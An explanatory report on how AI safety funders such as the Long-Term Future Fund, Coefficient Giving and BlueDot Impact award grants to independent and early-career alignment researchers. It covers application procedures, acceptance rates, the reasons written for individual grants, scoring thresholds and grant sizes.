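# What funders have published about grants to independent and early-career alignment researchers

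## The funders and how their grants work

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and especially how to keep very capable systems from acting against human interests. Most alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a non-profit research group. An independent researcher has no such employer and instead relies on a grant from a charitable fund, which pays a stipend for a set period while they work on their own project. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, according to its payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). A payout report is the fund's public list of its grants in a period, sometimes with written reasons for them.

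The same funders also pay early-career researchers, people with little or no record in the field, including students and people changing careers. An upskilling grant pays for study or practice, and the funder expects little research from it. Transition funding is a short grant meant to carry someone into a paid position or a degree programme. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* offers the example of a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some small projects, in order to move into safety research. (Coefficient Giving is the present name of Open Philanthropy.)

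These sums are awkwardly small for a large foundation. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written in late 2024, one of the fund's managers argued that most major funders start at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while others accept applications only at certain times or want a long track record. A typical stipend for one researcher, about $100,000 a year, is below that minimum. The manager also worried about independence, because AI companies fund a large fraction of technical safety work and people who hope to work for them may hesitate to criticise them. The essay was a fundraising appeal, which calls for some caution, but demand for the money was real. Usually, more than two-thirds of the participants in each cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, applied to the LTFF.

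When EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, launched a successor to the fund in August 2026, it predicted that most early-stage grants would achieve little or nothing and that an occasional large success would make up for the rest. One such success would be a grantee who becomes a research lead, meaning someone who heads a team or organisation, supervises researchers as faculty, or sets an agenda that others are paid to work on.

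### From application to final report

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes one grant from start to finish in unusual detail. BlueDot is a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026. Applicants spend about 45 minutes on a form that covers recent work, milestones, a simple budget and a "theory of change" (an account of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk). Staff first decide whether the request belongs in this programme or another. If it looks promising, they may read a work sample, ask the applicant a follow-up question, or consult an outside expert or a reference. They interview some applicants, then agree an amount and duration and arrange payment.

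During the grant, the recipient works on the transition full time, sends a short weekly update and talks regularly with a contact at BlueDot. At the end, the recipient writes a brief report on what they produced, what they learned and what they will do next. Recipients who find a full-time job midway return the unspent money. The payment is a fellowship grant and does not make the recipient an employee, so recipients have to handle their own taxes.

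BlueDot also considers what would happen to the person or project without the grant, which funders call the counterfactual. It does not require that the move be impossible without its help. Coefficient Giving was stricter and warned that it might turn down promising applicants who had found equivalent support elsewhere. It required less paperwork, though, asking for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and transcripts. It aimed to answer within six weeks. Grantees had to tell it about other income and changes in their enrolment.

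At the LTFF, fund managers decided which applications to fund, and most of them worked part-time alongside other jobs. By 2023, a single manager evaluated most applications, and the chair then reviewed each one. Managers gave numerical ratings, and an application needed an average rating above the funding threshold. A marginal grant is one so close to that threshold that slightly more or less money would decide whether it was made. When managers disagreed, they voted, and Zhang and colleagues say they generally leaned towards funding an application if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. The reasoning was that the fund would find more outstanding projects by backing those that excited one manager than those that everyone mildly approved of.

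Two other methods recur among these funders, the S-Process and regranting. In the S-Process, several evaluators state how much they value each application, the donors choose how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines these valuations and choices into an allocation. In regranting, a funder gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who awards it at their own discretion.

### Who still funds individuals

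The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity within the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, before it closed in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head gave several reasons for the closure, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Another was that unusual kinds of grants, including those to individuals, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk for the parent charity.

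The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, has a full-time head and still accepts individuals, with grants typically below $150,000. About a quarter of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million went to seed it. The LTFF's giving had already fallen before it closed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders last updated on 1 November, puts that giving at $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million, in 20 public grants, in 2025.

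Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of its money goes to organisations. Its programme for individuals began in 2020 and, according to *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*, was originally meant to pay for graduate study. The programme later added independent study, unpaid internships and periods of career exploration, and dropped the name "early-career funding program" to include older applicants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed the programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

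The programme BlueDot took over was originally meant to fund graduate study, but BlueDot generally will not pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants, worth $5.3 million in total, and 1,359 "rapid grants" of up to $20,000 each, worth $4.3 million in total.

Lightspeed Grants was a 2023 programme that promised fast decisions and took applications from both individuals and organisations. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit, ran it with about five evaluators. The programme's primary funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund's 2026 table of funders does not list Lightspeed. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who had announced Lightspeed, launched Lightcone Commons, a larger platform that is also open to individuals. Its organisers expected to give away about $45 million in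 the first round, but they had published no list of grantees by 1 November.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where applicants post proposals publicly and donors or regrantors decide whether to fund them. From January to the start of November 2026, donors gave $7.05 million through it to roughly 167 projects. According to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the public format means that applicants cannot explain private circumstances in confidence, and they have no guarantee that a donor or regrantor will look at their proposal.

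The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019 around Tallinn's giving, is relevant here mainly for its methods and its ties to the other funders. It runs S-Process rounds at least once a year and makes faster "speculation grants" between them. Its main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to what it describes as 114 organisations. SFF does not usually fund individual researchers, but it did recommend a grant to one named researcher, then withdrew the recommendation in October 2026.

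### The LTFF's growth and its acceptance rate

Only the LTFF has published application counts over several years. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, the departing chair, compared 2020 with the year to March 2023. Two payout reports give acceptance rates. The first is *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Amount |
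|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | about $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | about $9.1M |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | not given | 327 paid | 37.4% | $12.2M paid |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | 19.3% | $5.4M paid |

The first two percentages are grants divided by applications. The last two are the fund's own rates and include desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned away without a full evaluation. Excluding those raises the rates to 50.0% and 23.7%. The two middle rows cover overlapping periods but differ by seven points, probably because the fund counted applications differently for each, so small differences between rows mean little.

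The growth came partly from a change in the application process. Until Bergal became chair in February 2021, the fund ran three rounds a year with around 50 applications in each. She pushed for rolling applications, which let anyone apply at any time, and believed that this brought in good projects no other funder was in a position to support. Monthly applications rose from 35 in the second half of 2021 to 90 in early 2023. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a major source of money for the same causes. The LTFF raised its funding threshold at the end of that year and several more times in 2023.

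An applicant's chance of success roughly halved between the two payout reports. The fund had less money to give, and a rise in applications does not explain the drop, since 825 applications in eleven months is about 75 a month, fewer than in early 2023. People the LTFF funded in mid-2022 had met quite different standards from those it funded in late 2023, and any comparison of what the two groups went on to do has to allow for that.

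### Shared money and shared people

These funders did not form their views independently. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, wrote in a reply to Bergal that the managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. For larger and newer organisations, she said, they tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation. She thought this made people the managers already knew much more likely to get money.

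Tallinn was the main donor to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which counted $9.62 million of Lightspeed's recommendations in one of its own announced totals. Lightspeed's fastest grants came from the balances of participants in the SFF's speculation programme. Habryka was an LTFF fund manager, and his *Launching Lightspeed Grants* referred applicants to past LTFF and SFF grants as models of what he wanted to see. Manifund is also connected to the LTFF, because its founder was one of three people who shared a $200,000 LTFF grant in 2022 for an earlier project, the forecasting site Manifold Markets.

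The overlap has grown in 2026. Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, paid for $29.03 million of the SFF's main round and joined Tallinn in funding Lightcone Commons. Its evaluators include Habryka, the LTFF's former head Caleb Parikh, and Lowe Lundin, who runs the LTFF's successor. The Commons' first round included all pending LTFF applications whose applicants had agreed to share them.

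Funders have good reason to share information with each other. An always-open fund is exposed to adverse selection, meaning that its applicants tend to be people other funders have already rejected, and shared information gives it some protection. But because funders talk, two of them that back the same researcher, or draw the same lesson about supervision, may not have reached that view independently.

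The LTFF was never fully dependent on Open Philanthropy. Bergal warned readers of the 2023 payout report not to treat an LTFF decision as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would decide. In August 2023 the LTFF began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy, which eased the separation by matching small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF's own managers also disagreed often enough to need a voting procedure.

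### Gaps in the public record

Until the end of 2021, the LTFF required detailed payout reports, which covered nearly all its grantees. In the last of these reports, from *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), only two of the 34 grantees asked to be left out. Bergal then replaced the required write-ups with a database of short entries, because applications were overwhelming the fund's managers. She hoped that managers would still publish their reasons unprompted, but in 2023 she thought it obvious that this would not happen without her active encouragement.

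She also ended mandatory public reporting for grantees because she believed it would deter some good applicants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees chose to have no public entry. They received $1.41 million, about 11% of the funding the managers had recommended. In the following eleven months, 13 grantees had no public entry and another 25 were listed anonymously. These 38 received $1.32 million, about a quarter of everything the fund paid out. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the report for that period, had become a little more sceptical of such grants. The option was meant for sensitive personal situations and hazardous research, but Zhang suspected that some people now used it only because having a public funding source can be a nuisance.

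Bergal defended both changes as trading public knowledge for more and better grants, but acknowledged that others might weigh the trade differently. The changes make it harder to trace what became of the grantees, since nobody outside the fund can tell whether the missing people did better or worse than the rest. The published reasons also cover a selective set of grants. Zhang cautioned that the grants highlighted in the 2024 report were probably unlike the fund's average grant, and certainly unlike its marginal ones. Coefficient Giving's programme page profiles four past recipients, all of whom went on to work or doctoral study in the field.

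The LTFF's most recent narrative payout report covers the period ending in March 2024, though the fund's database continues to the second quarter of 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that give reasons for representative grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. As of 1 November, Manifund could find no public record of the new fund's grants.

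## Reasons funders wrote down when making grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) payout reports from 2019 to 2021 are the fullest public account of why a funder decided to pay particular researchers. For most grants, a fund manager wrote a few paragraphs on the applicant's background, the proposed work, the reasons to fund it and usually at least one worry. *May 2021* (2021) is the most useful of these reports because several managers explained their general rules as well as their decisions on individual grants. It covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. The regular team of Bergal, Habryka and Adam Gleave took part in that round with three guest managers, Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen.

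The write-ups tend to favour the grantee. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained in its April 2019 report that the manager most excited about a grant normally wrote it up, and the managers followed the same practice in the fund's *August 2019* (2019). From at least 2020, they also showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it.

The December 2021 report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues gives some idea of what that second step changes, because the fund accidentally published an early draft of Gleave's write-up on the Center for Election Science, a group that campaigns for a different voting method. The group complained in the comments that Gleave had ignored its corrections. Gleave then posted the later version, which suggests that grantees could change the text a little. In it, he allowed that the group might influence federal elections by changing state rules, but he kept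 his doubts about presidential elections and his estimate of the cost per voter, which the group also disputed.

### Adam Shimi's year of independent research

Adam Shimi asked for $60,000, a year's pay, to do independent alignment research and move into the field from theoretical computer science. He had finished a PhD in 2020 on distributed computing (the theory of how separate computers coordinate). Since mid-2020 he had worked with Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the mathematical theory of alignment. He had also written several posts for the Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field publish and discuss their work.

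Gleave, an alignment researcher, evaluated the application. He particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He thought that universities and AI companies give people too little reason to write clear summaries of other people's research. Shimi also planned to define goal-directedness formally. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but he expected the attempt to reveal hidden assumptions.

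Gleave looked for more than a promising topic. He wrote that he applied "a fairly high bar to long-term independent research" because it is hard to be productive in isolation, a view that others later publicly disputed. He gave three reasons for being more positive about Shimi. Shimi had gained research experience during his PhD, so he was more likely to make progress with little oversight. Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which provided some accountability and a second opinion. Shimi also wanted to work at an organisation eventually but had struggled to find a post during the pandemic, so the grant would support him while he looked.

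An hour a week is little supervision, roughly 50 hours over the year, so the argument depends heavily on the PhD. But Gleave's main doubt was also about the PhD, because Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations in total. They had appeared at respectable conferences, including one of the best in the area, but Gleave did not know the subject well enough to judge them and relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

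Hubinger was Shimi's mentor and one of the six managers, and he took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Bergal and colleagues record that he evaluated a further $17,355 grant to Shimi later in 2021. Shimi had found money tight, and Hubinger thought the extra funding would make him more productive. Hubinger did not say whether he was still mentoring Shimi.

### John Wentworth and "a sort of tenure"

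Hubinger mentioned neither a mentor nor a plan to take a job in his reasons for the $35,000 grant to John Wentworth in the same round. Even so, four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. A fifth scored it lower, and the sixth did not score it.

Wentworth wanted to build tools to test what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that the concepts people use are such natural features of the world that a trained AI system would end up with similar ones. If it is true, a system trained in the ordinary way might turn out aligned "by default". Hubinger found the project very exciting on his own view of the problem, though he did not expect it to change his mind much about alignment by default.

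Hubinger said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't liked the project. He argued that researchers who have already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that excite them but not others. He also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and considered MIRI researchers good judges of this kind of theory. Hubinger counted his own opinion as a third, and he worked at MIRI too, so all three opinions came from the same organization.

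The Shimi and Wentworth decisions can be reconciled because Gleave's bar was whether a person could be productive alone, and Wentworth had a long series of published posts showing that he could. His support resembled tenure, but it was short-term. Habryka (2019) lists an earlier grant to him of $30,000. At the end of 2021 the managers recommended $50,000 for six months of open-ended research, but referred the grant to a private donor because they were unsure that a charity could pay for work so loosely defined. The April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues lists a grant to Wentworth of $180,000 for a year, made in September 2022.

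An established researcher's standing could also help someone else get a grant. In May 2021 Hubinger approved $3,273 for David Reber to build a demonstration of an idea by Michael Cohen, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project and said he was honouring Cohen's "tenure". Reber had stopped working with Cohen by the next report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Hubinger recommended $28,320 for a replacement, James Bernardi, and preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. Later that year Habryka reasoned similarly about Aysajan Eziz, who received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka had little information on Eziz but was glad to see more people working with Wentworth.

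### Why Gleave hesitated to fund PhDs

The largest grant to an individual in the May 2021 report was $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Gleave thought there was a strong general case for such grants because a PhD teaches research skills, provides a useful credential and sometimes produces valuable research, but adverse selection often made him hesitate.

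He argues that PhD students have many other sources of money, including government fellowships, university bursaries, private endowments and supervisors' research grants. Most of the people the LTFF would want to support can easily get one of these, so those who still need the LTFF are disproportionately people whom other funders have rejected. Applying to the LTFF is therefore a mild warning sign, even if the fund's managers see nothing wrong with the application.

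The warning applies only if the other funders had a chance to say yes. Elders was not a UK citizen, so after Brexit he was ineligible for most British PhD funding. The remaining sources had earlier deadlines, and waiting for them would have delayed his start by a year. His lack of funding was therefore little evidence about his ability. He also received five PhD offers, including ones from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and University College London. The offers are slightly weaker evidence of his ability than they seem, because Gleave also noted that having funding was important to securing one.

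Other managers also pointed to a rule or a date to explain why an applicant lacked funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, up to $150,000 for a PhD at Cambridge because he had applied after the university's funding deadline. In May 2021 Bergal funded a biosecurity student at Oxford whose offer had come too late for other sources. When she approved $250,000 for a Belgian applicant's undergraduate degree in California at the end of 2021, she worried instead that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who only pretended to care about the fund's priorities.

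An applicant can pass this test and still not need the grant very much. Gleave expected that the fund's PhD grants had mostly let people start a programme sooner, without changing their careers in the long run, because most talented researchers find the money somewhere. By his account, the $250,000 partly paid for a start one year earlier. His main worry was that Elders might choose a thesis topic with no bearing on the long-term future and then find it hard to move away from it, since teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work.

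### The price of an extra hour

Gleave also tried to estimate the dollar value of research time when writing about a $41,869 grant to an anonymous PhD student at Oxford. The student lived on a university stipend of £15,000 (about $21,000) a year and planned to buy home office equipment, a cleaning service, meal replacements to save time on cooking, and similar things.

Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would let a student in this position do two to eight more hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year, that is 100 to 400 hours, so each extra hour costs $50 to $200. He would be very excited to buy an hour of the median junior safety researcher's time at $50 and would still weakly favour buying it at $100. At $200 he would lean against it but feel uncertain.

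The estimate ranges from a price Gleave would gladly pay to one he would probably refuse. If his limit is $100 an hour, a $20,000 grant has to free at least four hours a week. But he said he could easily go four times higher or lower, depending on the candidate's record and fit for the work. The limit becomes $400 for an outstanding student, which justifies the grant even if it frees only two hours a week, and $25 for a weak one, in which case eight hours a week are not enough. The decision therefore depends more on the evaluator's opinion of the student than on the calculation. The hours were also a guess, and Gleave cited no evidence of what earlier top-ups had achieved, although the fund had made several and this student was already on a second one.

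By the same calculation, Shimi's $60,000 grant looks cheap, at $30 an hour for a full-time year of about 2,000 hours. Gleave did not make this comparison, and the hours are not equivalent, since a PhD student does the extra work with a supervisor and a lab nearby. Still, the comparison suggests that his high bar for independent research had more to do with how much a person achieves alone than with the cost of their time.

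Gleave would pay somewhat more for people already doing research. He preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produce one unit. Both groups produce 11 units in total, so his preference depends on the other effects of adding people. Communication takes more effort in a larger field, because ten people form 45 possible pairs and eleven form 55. A field's reputation, which affects who joins next, also depends partly on its average member. This reasoning supports giving more money to proven researchers before funding newcomers. It is of little help in choosing among newcomers, because nobody knows in advance which of them will produce 1.1 units, and a few may produce far more.

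Gleave's biggest concern about the Oxford student was that none of the student's work so far was directly aimed at improving the long-term future. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that the student would not change direction within three years, and wrote that he would regret the grant if that happened. Few write-ups contain such a definite forecast. The three years ended in 2024, but nobody outside the fund can check the result because the student is anonymous.

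The calculation put a dollar value on an argument Gleave had already made. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2020* (2020), he supported a $10,000 grant to Vincent Luczkow, a student at the Montreal institute Mila, where stipends were worth about $18,000 to $21,500 a year. American universities typically offered at least $40,000, and even there Gleave had seen financial worries make students less productive. In November 2020 he recommended up to $40,000 for an anonymous student who could not afford a new laptop. Because this was the fund's first anonymous grant, the managers asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher outside the fund, to review it. Shah thought it clearly deserved funding.

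In July 2021, Gleave recommended $85,530 for Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a PhD student at Cambridge, and referred readers back to the May reasoning. However, funders probably did not usually make explicit calculations. One evaluator, commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 grant recommendations, described comparing each application with an imagined "breakeven" grant. If an application cost three times as much as that grant, the evaluator asked whether three breakeven grants would do more good.

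### Conditions that recur

The other managers looked for much the same evidence as Gleave. The table lists what they cited in ten write-ups from 2019 to 2023 on independent research or study.

| Grantee | Report | Amount | Record | Mentor | Expected next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus Lummis | April 2019 | $10,000 | Had organised a safety event | None named | PhD |
| Tegan McCaslin | April 2019 | $30,000 | Had worked at AI Impacts, a research group | None named | Job in the field |
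| Vanessa Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | Long record, strong references | None named | None given |
| Lee Sharkey | November 2020 | $44,668 | Master's research, preliminary results | None named | PhD |
| Adam Shimi | May 2021 | $60,000 | PhD, forum posts | Hubinger | Job in the field |
| John Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | Long record, strong references | None named | None given |
| Joe Collman | July 2021 | $35,000 | Two earlier grants | None named | None given |
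| Alex Flint | July 2021 | $80,000 | A year of admired independent work | None named | None given |
| Aysajan Eziz | December 2021 | $45,000 | Little known | Wentworth | None given |
| Joseph Bloom | April 2023 | $50,000 | First results, top marks on a course | None named | Job in the field |

Kosoy, Wentworth and Flint had the strongest records, and their evaluators mentioned neither a mentor nor a plan to move on. People with thinner records usually had one or the other. Among successful applicants, a strong record seems to have substituted for supervision. The reports cannot show whether a mentor or a plan made the difference, because they do not cover rejected applicants, many of whom may have had both. The Long-Term Future Fund later partly filled this gap with posts such as *The grant decision boundary*, which lists fictionalised versions of grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected.

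Funders often judged a researcher's record by their reputation among other researchers. Habryka said he did not fully understand Kosoy's mathematical theory of alignment and relied on references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing. When the fund supported her again in 2023, he still based his view of her work mostly on other people's opinions.

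In April 2019, Alex Turner, a PhD student, received $30,000 on Habryka's recommendation. Turner worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for side effects. Habryka thought they were very unlikely to solve the core problems, and said he would probably not have recommended the grant without the endorsement of researchers he trusted. But he admired how Turner worked, particularly his habit of studying textbooks in public and asking early for criticism.

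In 2023, after several more grants to Turner, Habryka recommended another $220,000, although he still disagreed with much of the research. An approach he thought fruitless had produced more insight than he expected, and he now also wanted to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong.

References were also decisive when there was little other evidence. In 2020 Habryka recommended $40,000 for Tushant Jha, who had published little, mostly because of strong references and a few good conversations. Readers cannot see these references, so they cannot judge how well the referees knew the work or how independent they were of each other. In April 2019 another manager, Alex Zhu, funded three independent researchers at $30,000 each for almost the same reason: their directions were promising and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he spoke to them. One of the three had co-founded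 a company with him. Zhu said MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three people's work, though managers rarely named an outside judge in advance.

The managers also became more explicit about their worries over working alone. In 2019 Habryka presented McCaslin's first grant as breathing space after she had left a job. He thought helping a trusted person find a new place would take fewer resources than bringing in a stranger. By May 2021 she had applied for a third grant, of $80,401, to continue her research on AI forecasting. Eth approved it because of her earlier reports, despite some doubt that independent work was the best arrangement for her.

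Eth also described the dangers of working independently, as McCaslin did. He thought the worst was that research could drift away from what the field needs and end up with almost no value, though he saw no sign of this in her work. He added that independent researchers get little feedback on their projects or skills, and that their results reach fewer people because no organisation circulates them. He thought McCaslin's work had received less attention than it deserved. He suggested publishing more unfinished work, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum, where others could notice and criticise it. That would help with feedback and attention, but it relies on strangers finding time to give the feedback a supervisor would give as part of the job.

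Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, was blunter in 2023 about Bloom, who wanted six months of funding to study the internal workings of small AI models trained by trial and error. Larsen thought working at an organisation was generally more productive than independent research, and he encouraged Bloom to apply to several. But he thought the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and that it would then be great to pay him to work alone. Gleave had made a similar allowance for Shimi's job search. Both managers treated independent research as a reasonable second choice for good people whom the organisations had no room for.

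### Instalments and renewals

The clearest example of payment in instalments comes from outside alignment research. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to spend a year investigating practical ways to protect people working on the long-term future and make them more productive, such as better air quality and earthquake preparation. A joint committee of several funders split this into two payments of $53,000, with the second dependent on a satisfactory progress report after six months. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy each agreed to pay half of each instalment. Jonas Vollmer, who represented the LTFF's parent organisation, said the grant was split because the request was relatively large and nobody yet knew whether the project would succeed in the longer term.

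The same reasoning would apply to many of the fund's research grants, but the managers seldom wrote such a condition into them. They made short grants and reassessed when the person reapplied. Habryka warned in 2019 that if McCaslin applied after six months for funding to do more solo research, he would spend much longer reading her work and talking to her. In December 2021 Gleave gave an anonymous applicant $14,125 for three months of work on a speculative tool for inspecting neural networks, with the idea of renewing the grant if the results were promising.

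The write-up on Joe Collman shows how lenient a renewal could be. Collman studied AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. The fund had supported him in 2019 and 2020, and he applied for another $35,000 in 2021. Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in the debate proposal and thought his latest idea had potential, though it had no detailed write-up yet. Gleave would normally have wanted a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding, but he gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research may take time to produce results. He said he would give more weight to concrete output at any future renewal.

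A series of short grants leaves both sides less certain than Jacobson's arrangement did. Jacobson knew when the review would come and how much money depended on it. A researcher on short grants has to reapply each time, to managers whose standards may have changed.

### Shorter reasons, then results

The detailed write-ups did not last. Bergal and colleagues had already shortened most of them in the December 2021 report. One anonymous researcher received $90,000 for six months, 50% more than Shimi had received for a year, and Bergal justified the grant in one sentence about the person's strong track record. The report appeared more than eight months after the grants it covers. Asked about the delay, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, replied that writing reports took time away from making grants.

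After a delay like this, a published explanation can mix the reasons for a grant with its results. By the time the December 2021 report came out, at least one of the projects in it had finished, and Gleave included that project's findings in his explanation of the grant. In the report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues described six of the 141 grants at length and gave some of them a separate paragraph on outcomes. Zhang wrote all six descriptions after the decisions, and the managers who had evaluated the grants checked the text.

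The fund may have become more cautious over these years, or it may have recruited managers who were already cautious. It is hard to tell which, because the people explaining the grants changed. Habryka wrote about individual researchers from 2019 to 2023 and was willing throughout to trust a person whose project he doubted or did not understand. The strongest reservations about independent work came from Gleave, Eth and Larsen, none of whom wrote for the April 2019 report.

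The 2024 report does not resolve this, since it contains less about the original decisions. Its entry on Logan Smith describes what his team published and how it compares with similar work at Anthropic. Zhang did not mention a mentor or a plan to take a job, or explain why the fund first agreed to pay Smith.

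## Scores, funding thresholds and grant size

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote for donors in August 2023, explains how the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications. The fund assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who considered its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded the funding threshold.

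In principle, zero meant that the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project itself would probably do harm. In practice, managers used the scale differently. One manager who suspected mild harm but wasn't confident usually gave a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave a negative score and offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

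The choice could decide a grant. Suppose two managers each score an application 4 and a third suspects it is slightly harmful. If the third gives it +1, the average is 3.0, which passes every threshold the fund has published, but a score of −1 lowers the average to 2.33, which fails at a threshold of 2.5.

The scores were rough. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and they scored applications clearly above or below it less carefully. An application scoring 4 was therefore not necessarily twice as valuable as one scoring 2. By 2023, most applications had only one evaluator, so the "average" was often one person's score.

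### How the threshold moved

On a ten-point scale, the threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Many applications scored between these thresholds. Bergal and colleagues estimated that a threshold of 2.5 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first rise in the threshold to the drop in money across the whole field, and the later rises to a shortage of cash at the LTFF. The threshold peaked around September 2023. By spring 2024, donations had brought it back to roughly its early-2023 level, which implies about 2.5, though the fund gave no figure.

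The threshold also varied by subject. The fund became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because other funders and employers had taken an interest in it. Zhang and colleagues partly credited the LTFF's own grantees for that interest.

When the fund closed, it divided its remaining money between its successor and a final set of grants. EA Funds said one advantage of this was that the managers would not have to lower their standards much to spend the money. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can expected the final grants in late 2026. Most of the money for those grants was to go through Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process instead of averaging scores. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

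### What different budgets would have bought

Zhang and Parikh wanted donors to see what an extra dollar would pay for, which is usually less impressive than a charity's average or best work. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, added up their costs from the top down, and grouped them by the total budget needed to reach each one. The two picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones. The table shows one fictional example from each group, all of them research grants to individuals.

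| Six-month budget | Threshold | Fictional grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | Highly recommended theory PhD graduate in a cheap area, one year studying how advanced models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Machine learning PhD, one year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Recent master's graduate, nine months with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
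| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Computer science PhD, one year to move into a more theoretical field | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Junior software engineer, six more months of alignment research at an institution | $40,000 |

The applicant in the $7.5 million row had a PhD but had already received a grant to learn machine learning safety and had produced no substantial results. The PhD was evidently not enough to make up for that. The first applicant also had a PhD, along with strong recommendations and low living costs.

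Price alone does not explain the ranking. The most expensive grant in the table is in the second group, while a $2,000 trip to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference is in the last group because the managers did not think the research mattered much. The examples are too few and too altered to support finer comparisons. Zhang and Parikh left out most of what they would have known about each applicant, although they said this information strongly affected real scores.

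A reader also pointed out that picking applications at random gives a tiny grant the same chance of appearing as a large one, although donors care where the dollars go. By the reader's calculation, the LTFF's 5th-percentile grant was $2,000 and its 95th-percentile grant was $169,000. One of the post's authors agreed that the selection should probably have taken grant size into account.

The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months while its threshold was 2.0, because it did not receive enough good applications. By 2023 it was receiving more applications and, in the managers' view, better ones, so returning to the old threshold would have cost more than it had before.

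### A recent graduate near the threshold

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, who is about to graduate or has recently graduated from a leading university and asks for six to twelve months' pay to work on a research project. A fairly prominent safety researcher is mentoring the applicant and is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of their advisers are not. The applicant has joined reading groups or attended conferences and seems more capable than average, but has done nothing exceptional.

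Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. An application scoring 2.2, for example, would have been funded in October 2022 but not in December, and by August 2023 it would have been 0.7 points below the funding threshold.

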